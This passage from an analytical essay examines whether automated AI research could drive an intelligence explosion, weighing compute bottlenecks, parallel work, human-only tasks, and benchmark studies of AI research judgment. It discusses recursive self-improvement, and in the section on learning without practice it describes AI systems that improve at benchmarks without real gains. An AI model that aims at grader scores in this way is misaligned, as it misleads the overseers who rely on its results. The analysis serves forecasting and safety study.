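With the median values, the feedback loop contributes little. The gain from extra labour, αλ, is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so each doubling takes about 97% (2^(−0.05)) as long as the last, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' example. After a sixth of the distance to the limits, r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. Most of the speed-up in the median case therefore comes from the initial jump in labour, and the loop mainly keeps progress from slowing too soon. Runs with a high r and distant limits produce more dramatic outcomes.

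The simulation also doesn't separate the two stages, because the AIs' numbers, speed and ability all rise together. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in effective compute might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. They describe 30,000 AIs doing research at the level of top human experts becoming 30 million superintelligent ones.

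### Counting only efficiency

In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden estimate what r would be if only runtime efficiency improved, a case much closer to the efficiency stage. They again start from 1.4. They lower it to about 1 because gains in training efficiency may not fully carry over to runtime efficiency, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to include methods such as distillation, lower precision and sending easy tasks to smaller models. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1.

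That looks too optimistic by the standards of their main estimate, where they reduced r by a quarter because compute for experiments would stop growing, then multiplied it by 9/16 because the scale of the hardware would be fixed. The second reduction came from comparing Epoch AI's figures with OpenAI's, which track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Both reductions seem to apply at least as well to an efficiency stage, but the appendix makes neither. Together they would lower its range from 1–2 to roughly 0.4–0.8, even before allowing for returns to worsen over time.

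These numbers are too unreliable to rule out an r above 1. But the case for accelerating growth is weaker for running costs alone than for software in general, because much of the higher estimate comes from AI getting smarter.

### How strong the loop is today

People still do part of the research at AI companies, so better software doesn't yet increase research effort in proportion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what the present loop would need for "self-sustaining acceleration". By this they mean that AI's own contribution is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, without any growth in human labour or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

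r × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of training efficiency on AI ability) > 1

Ability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective training compute grows 2.7-fold. The growth rate of training efficiency divided by that of research inputs, r, is estimated at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. With these values, efficiency gains can feed on themselves only if each extra ECI point increases research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

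For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies didn't show that AI made engineers any faster, but staff at Anthropic more recently reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

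They also describe how the loop could accelerate for a while and then stall. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, and one of their examples is making models cheaper to run. But suppose two processes each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that one's compute use a hundredfold reduces the total by slightly less than half, and further work on it saves almost nothing. Other improvements, such as better low-level code, can yield only limited gains. These points make an early burst of efficiency gains more plausible but give less reason to expect it to continue for several orders of magnitude.

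The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but he sees no runaway acceleration and points out that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

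Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the fourfold gain would leave the loop too weak by a factor of less than 2. The two positions are easier to reconcile if self-reports greatly overstate AI's effect on a company's total research effort. In that model, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that AI had multiplied total effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, calls himself agnostic because the argument depends on many assumptions.

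Less than six weeks later, new evidence challenged Naam's claim about acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, including results for unreleased models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that over the past year, Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. On the company's version of the ECI, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

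The evidence that progress has sped up depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. Naam wrote before METR published the internal results.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, Lorica notes, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR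 saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it had little confidence in that conclusion.

A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but didn't show that progress would keep accelerating if compute stopped growing. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The benchmarks measure what the models can do, so they aren't direct evidence about r for running costs.

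In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. If the answers were right, though, 12 times the labour would have roughly doubled the pace of progress. That is almost the same as the speed-up implied by Davidson and Houlden's median payoff to extra labour, since 12^0.3 is about 2.1.

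## What could slow or stop the efficiency stage

In the growth equation, only duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas slow progress. A company with millions of AI researchers would run into other limits, starting with a shortage of chips for testing their ideas.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose the AI workforce grows a hundredfold while the compute for experiments stays the same. How much the extra researchers help depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a larger workforce can keep adding to research effort by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort hits a ceiling because untested ideas pile up. The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting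 level, with researchers and compute weighted equally.

| Size of the workforce | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times larger | 30 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 10,000 times larger | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 | 1 |

When σ is 0, extra researchers are as useless as extra drivers for a fixed number of lorries.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs only the usual r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour is weighted by its share of the research input, which is the correction that lowered the estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of humans could then set one off, which they consider fairly implausible.

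The estimate of σ comes from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

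Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of experiments a company can run is then its research compute divided by the compute of one such run, so if both grow tenfold, the number stays the same. On this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of perfect complements.

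The answer depends on whether we use the price of a unit of compute or the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute got cheaper per unit, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, compute took a growing share of companies' spending. Companies that spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are probably using it in place of something else, whereas companies that do so as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it.

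Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from above the threshold to 0.89, which is about one standard error below it.

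The best reply to the pessimistic case is that small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can learn about a model from a version a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether an explosion happens, so the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models to large ones. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, since people already extrapolate from very small models, but they call the evidence on compute mixed.

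No published estimate of σ treats running costs separately. Experiments on reducing these costs plausibly need less compute than experiments on new training methods. To test a rewritten kernel, an AI researcher can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs and speed. Testing a lower-precision version of a model takes a set of trial problems but no new training run. The efficiency stage also aims to keep models' ability roughly constant, so the training runs that experiments have to imitate needn't grow. They could even shrink as training becomes more efficient, which would allow more full-size experiments on the same chips.

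However, a developer has to pay to train the smaller models that bring the tenfold savings. Checking that a cheaper model can still do research could also be expensive, because the convincing test is to give it long research projects. Cheap experiments would therefore help more with a series of modest savings than with a single thousandfold saving.

The company could also move chips from running AI researchers to experiments, but this helps much less the second time. Suppose the two uses start with equal amounts of compute. After a tenfold gain in runtime efficiency, the company could run its original workforce on a tenth of the chips and move the rest, giving experiments 1.9 times as much compute as before. Another tenfold gain would raise that only to 1.99 times.

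### Dividing the work

With λ at 0.7, the growth equation implies that a thousand times as many researchers make progress 126 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 16,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would have. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

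Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. If that technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

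Adding more AI researchers can speed up AI research only so much, partly because some steps have to happen in order and partly because the researchers have to coordinate. A million of them would each need something useful to do, and they would have to learn from one another's results. Copies of one model also tend to share the same biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

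AIs that do research also have advantages. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-off improvement when they replace people. Developers might eventually make them more varied than a human team. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and objects mainly to using past growth rates to predict one, especially its date. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these growth models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question.

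Work on reducing the cost of running AI is probably easier to split up than most AI research, since thousands of agents could each try to speed up a different piece of code. A limit on parallel work would also be less of a problem for the two-stage scenario than for a full singularity, because the efficiency stage doesn't require growth that keeps accelerating.

### Tasks that only people can do

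The scenario starts from full automation, but a company might get close and then find that a few tasks still need people. Tadepalli models this by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and treating the tasks as complements. However cheap AI becomes, research output then has a ceiling:

ceiling = output of the human researchers alone ÷ (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

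σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. At that value, if people have to do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by at most about 6. If they have to do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is about 370, but it would be only 10 if tasks couldn't replace one another at all.

Research tasks that only humans can do are a bigger obstacle in an efficiency stage than in a broader intelligence explosion. In a broader explosion, AI becomes more capable and takes over more of these tasks, which raises the limit on how much it can speed up research. AI's abilities hardly change during the efficiency stage, so that limit stays the same. If humans still had to do a tenth of a company's research, the company could benefit greatly from cheaper AI, but it couldn't sustain the feedback loop without making its AI more capable.

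Tadepalli's data suggest that the share of work only people can do has been shrinking quickly. The estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes successfully half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. In simulations of the whole loop, both efficiency and ability improved fast enough for an explosion in 49% of runs, only ability did in 37%, and only efficiency did in 7%. So slow progress in cutting running costs looks like a more common obstacle than tasks that still need people. But the model leaves out compute for experiments and assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length. Choosing a research direction might take a person only an afternoon and still be hard to automate.

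*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks of this kind don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In its model, research in one sector can make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

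That result gives only limited support to an efficiency stage on fixed chips, because the model draws on progress and money from outside software. Chan and colleagues also point out that there are no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate. Forethought estimated a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65% for the loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% for the one in which AI expands chip production.

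### Gains that needed bigger training runs

Researchers estimated r from a period in which the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated how much the gains in training efficiency depended on that growth in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that the training efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. Most inventions cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all the tested inventions combined cut it by less than a factor of ten.

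The rest seems to come mainly from improvements that help more as training runs grow. The most important was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older network design. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. A better balance between model size and training data added a further factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

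Training efficiency can therefore appear to improve when nobody has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of sparse transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

On fixed chips, the efficiency gains that come automatically from larger training runs stop. If 88% of the past doublings disappeared and research effort had grown just as fast, estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 would fall to between 0.14 and 0.23. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a company entering the efficiency stage would already have enormous training runs, so a new design that works well at large scale would deliver its full benefit at once. The company would lose only the further gains from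 making runs bigger. It might have trouble finding such a design, though, because a design that works well in large runs can look unimpressive in small experiments.

The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, so their 2023 figures depend on a long extrapolation. They included no inventions after 2023 and had only rough published estimates for better training data. They measured the arithmetic needed for training, which leaves out methods that get more arithmetic per second out of a chip, such as faster kernels and lower precision. These methods reduce running costs without larger training runs.

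Some savings in running costs, such as those from training a small model on extra text, depend on larger training budgets. Such savings may account for part of the roughly threefold yearly software gain estimated in *The Price of Progress*, but a company with a fixed supply of chips can make them only a limited number of times.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that savings overlap. The separate gains from the inventions they tested multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but combining the inventions produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. If a thousand AI researchers each found a 1% saving, the total could be much smaller than multiplication suggests.

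### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to find the next. In practice, AI researchers have to find, build and deploy an improvement before it can help them. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and shows that growth can become infinite by a fixed date (a vertical asymptote) only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one.

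Solomonoff's model of ever-faster chips meets the condition on time, because each round takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If the nth round instead took six months divided by n, the first would take six months, the second three and the third two. These rounds also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to keep the total time finite. Ten of them take about 18 months, a hundred take 31 and a thousand take 45. Only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so there is no asymptote, even if each round multiplies efficiency by a million.

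Efficiency becomes infinite in Chan and colleagues' example because the doublings keep getting shorter, but Ord's result means that shorter doublings aren't enough on their own. Doubling times can also fall because each round of improvement achieves more, and that can't produce an asymptote if rounds have a minimum length, which Ord thinks they almost certainly do.

A minimum length for each round of improvement wouldn't prevent an efficiency stage. If each round took a month and let AI do 30% more work per chip, efficiency would rise 23-fold in a year and a hundredfold in about a year and a half. Ord considers a path of this kind plausible and describes it in phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate.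 Finally, the improvements run out and progress levels off. Even if the shape of the curve didn't change, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

In the efficiency stage, rounds of improvement are shortest when AI researchers change a model's scaffolding. Rounds should also be short for kernels and the systems that share work among chips, because the researchers can use a new version as soon as it passes its tests. Lowering a model's precision or training a better draft model takes longer but doesn't require a new main model. Distillation requires training a new model, though a small one. The longest rounds involve training a large model from scratch, which can take months. These rounds could get shorter if the company used gains in training efficiency to reproduce the same ability with less compute, but not if it kept training bigger models.

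The short rounds would probably give the efficiency stage a fast start. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. After that, the pace would depend on how often the company could train a new model.

### Signs of levelling off

With the number of chips fixed, efficiency and the workforce double together, so the clearest sign of a slowdown would be a longer time between doublings. If the chip time needed for a fixed set of research tasks halved in three months, then in four and then in six, the feedback loop would be weakening. Prices would be a poor substitute for this measure because a company can change them without saving any chip time. A single slow doubling would be weak evidence of a slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in training came in occasional large jumps separated by long periods of small refinements,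 so an apparent plateau could just be the wait for the next model.

If the rounds stay the same length instead of getting shorter, but each still brings the same percentage gain, the workforce is still growing quickly at a steady rate. If the gain per round keeps shrinking, the savings are running out.

Experiments could help identify the cause of a slowdown. If moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments speeds up progress, compute for experiments is the bottleneck. To test for a limit on parallel work, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. A growing queue of projects waiting for human decisions would indicate that automation was incomplete.

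Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, especially when the numbers are noisy and close to the threshold. Running costs could also stop falling because the company chose to put its researchers and chips into making AI more capable.

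## Using a large AI workforce to design smarter systems

During the efficiency stage, a company could switch most of its automated researchers from making AI cheaper to making it more capable. Each would still be only about as good as a human expert, but the company would be betting that enough of them, working fast enough, could design a system far better than themselves.

### What the researchers would work on

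Some of the AI workers would look for new architectures and learning methods. The switch from LSTMs to transformers shows how much one new design can help, and a company with millions of AI researchers could explore thousands of candidate designs. Small automated searches of this kind already exist. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues list several in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), including AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to algorithms and automatic tests score the results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps those that do well on programming benchmarks.

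Other AI workers would build training tasks. In reinforcement learning, an AI practises in an "environment" that sets a problem and scores the attempt. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) describes how an engineer at Mechanize, a company that makes environments, spends a week building one that is meant to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that AI now improves one patch at a time. But a million AI researchers as good as that engineer could build a million environments a week, and there might not be enough compute to train on them all.

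The workforce could also improve systems after their main training. OpenAI says GPT‑5.6 Sol did some of this work on the smaller model Luna, saving the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical and safety document, doesn't mention it.

Nearly all of this work needs experiments, so the fixed supply of chips would limit it too.

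### Numbers, speed and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The efficiency stage would produce something like a collective superintelligence, with some extra speed, whereas the superintelligence stage requires a quality superintelligence.

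Bostrom thought that any of these forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. In narrow fields, people have already built systems more capable than themselves. The engineers who built the best chess and Go programs play far worse than the programs do. They didn't need to know the best moves because they could tell which program was better by counting wins, but there is no such simple test for general intelligence.

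How long "eventually" would be depends on what economists would call returns, meaning how much an AI gains when it puts its own mental work into building bigger, faster or better-designed minds. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares several possibilities. In the most pessimistic, the "intelligence fizzle", the easy discoveries are gone and performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only logarithmically more than one. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would only double what they achieve, whereas the growth equation gives a 126-fold speed-up.

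Yudkowsky describes the fizzle but argues for a much faster takeoff. One of his arguments is that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in mental ability don't seem to have become exponentially harder. Another is that people have never been able to use the benefits of farming, science or computing to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so the history of human research may be a poor guide. Yudkowsky admits that his account of evolution is heavily oversimplified, but thinks a more careful one leads to roughly the same conclusion.

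Adding more AI researchers may help little, while making them more intelligent helps a lot. In that case, the workforce would only have to make one substantial advance in ability, and the more capable system could then take over the research. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If true, this would help explain how progress could continue after the first advance, but it wouldn't show that researchers of the same ability could make that advance, however many there were.

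### What a tenfold gain buys

Ryan Greenblatt tried to put numbers on this in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which appeared in June 2025. It is the source of the estimate that Davidson and Houlden cite for a millionfold gain. Greenblatt guesses that after full automation, each tenfold gain in effective compute from better software could buy all of the following at once:

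- three times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- about 1.2 standard deviations of ability.

A standard deviation measures how far people in a group typically differ from the average. In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone three standard deviations above ranks about 2,700th. The best person is about five standard deviations above the median.

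Greenblatt's example starts with 20,000 AI systems, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working 50 times as fast. Raw speed accounts for only a factor of five, and the rest comes from working around the clock, coordinating better and sometimes switching to a cheaper, faster model. The table applies the exchange rates to this starting point, rounding as Greenblatt does.

| | At full automation | After a thousandfold gain | After a millionfold gain |
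|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 600,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50 times | 100 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human researchers | 1 million | 60 million | 4 billion |
| Ability compared with the best human AI researcher | 0.5 standard deviations below | about 3 above | nearly 7 above |

Greenblatt's median guess is a millionfold gain in the first year. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, even a thousandfold gain in that time was only slightly more likely than not.

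A system three standard deviations above the best researcher is eight above the profession's median. Greenblatt calculates that finding someone seven above the median would take about 400,000 Earths, and suspects that the limit for human brains is somewhere between seven and nine. If the exchange rates are right, a thousandfold gain would produce AI researchers about as able as a human could be, and a millionfold gain would go well beyond that.

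The figure of 1.2 comes mostly from exam results. GPT‑4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT‑3.5, and it scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. Each of OpenAI's early reasoning models scored about one standard deviation higher than the previous one in programming and mathematics contests, and Greenblatt thinks each step was roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. Two rougher comparisons suggest larger gains. The correlation between brain size and IQ implies two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero implies two to four.

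The estimate is higher than the language-model results alone would support. When a reader asked about this, Greenblatt replied that a lower estimate would also be reasonable, especially if there are no major breakthroughs. Exams are a doubtful measure of research ability, because their questions are short and have known answers. Greenblatt suspects that counting in standard deviations exaggerates progress around the level of the best humans, which is where the superintelligence stage begins. The returns to extra ability could shrink sharply just beyond the human range, where nobody has any data.

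A company couldn't simply trade the extra copies for more ability, because many improvements only make AI cheaper or faster. Greenblatt expects that focusing entirely on ability would raise the gain only to about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations. The rates also largely exclude inventions that make AI smarter but much more expensive to run.

Greenblatt checks the result by a different method. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the best few, a gap of about three standard deviations. Greenblatt's median estimate for the first year after automation is five years' worth of progress, which would then add 7.5 standard deviations. But if AI crossed the gap in one year while AI research was already running at three times its normal speed, the gap would represent three years of normal progress, and five years' worth would add only about 5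 standard deviations.

### Research with answers that can be checked

A large workforce is most useful when success is easy to recognise. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, 10,000 independent attempts should produce about ten successes, and an automatic checker can pick them out.

Some AI research suits this approach well. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which AI agents beat human experts at a task with a numerical score. In one, agents searched through many ways to train a small language model to find faster ones. In another, agents worked in parallel on using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, though the comparison with humans was limited.

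In both cases the agents had a fixed score to improve, so they didn't have to decide what was worth studying or what would count as success.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI can choose its own experiments. It gave 20 models eight problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of one H100 chip. At least two human experts did the same job on each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt set the standard.

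The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost about a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

For a company with a fixed number of chips, choosing experiments twice as well has about the same effect as doubling its compute for experiments, so the result bears directly on whether an AI workforce could get around a shortage of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that improvements in research judgment alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and the higher figure depends on the trend continuing and carrying over to research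 at the leading companies.

There are reasons for doubt. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. When they compared only the final scores, ignoring how much compute each model had used, they found no acceleration. The gains also come from having a better researcher, and the test didn't measure how much a thousand copies of that researcher would add.

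### Research without a clear score

Inventing a new kind of AI would also require researchers to decide which questions are worth asking and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ too much from a model's training data. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use, chips for experiments and internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

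They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the test, twelve of the project's collaborators had given a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas. But the agents gave up on their most ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT‑5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions, but it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days.

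More copies wouldn't necessarily help with failures like these. If a thousand agents all abandon good ideas too early, their projects could be thoroughly documented but still unsuccessful.

The test had only two questions, too few to measure how often agents fail. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking an imminent runaway to superintelligence is unlikely. Models have since improved, and the Opus model that beat the experts at designing experiments is newer than the one that failed here. But that comparison used set problems with numerical scores, so it doesn't show that AI can now do well without them.

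The agents' AI reviewers offer some hope, because they never accepted a draft and raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders. If AI can recognise bad research better than it can avoid producing it, a company could start many projects and keep only the best, or train its AI researchers on the reviewers' judgments. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers could distinguish good research from bad. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

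*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the models were close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing.

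The comparison favours the humans, who could discuss the proposals before giving their final scores. Before the discussions, agreement between researchers was only 53%. With 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Safety research may be harder to judge than research on making AI more capable, which more often has a benchmark as its target. But this kind of judgment doesn't seem to come automatically with general ability, since models that lead on other tests did no better than chance.

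Weak judgment matters more as the number of ideas grows. Suppose a company has 1,024 proposals and picks one in a ten-round knockout tournament. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the best proposal has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of winning. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the chance is still only about 7%. Asking more judges would help a lot if their mistakes were independent, because a majority of 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so asking 101 of them would help much less. The company would have to use compute to test many more of the proposals.

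*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the ideas of AI agents with the research that humans later published. An AI idea that nobody pursued could still be good, so the benchmark also included a blind comparison by experts. They rated the AI proposals that didn't match later human research as less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the AI hadn't anticipated. However, the human ideas had an advantage because they came from papers, and many failed projects are never published.

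### Learning without practice

Reed argues that even if AIs become excellent at AI research, they won't quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. Reed invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. A system that improves itself inside a data centre can only aim at benchmarks, so it might seem to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at the tests. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that pass an automatic grader on SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark.

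The argument begins with the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains enormous amounts of code, whereas for most other work it contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For instance, language models can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion without playing it very well.

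A more efficient learning method would need less data, but Reed answers that for most tasks the relevant data don't exist. Reed also doesn't think AI could simulate them, because researchers would have no way to tell whether a simulation of, say, running a company was realistic. And some of the information exists only once real customers, voters or competitors have responded to what the AI does. On this view, general superintelligence couldn't arrive until companies were using AI throughout the economy.

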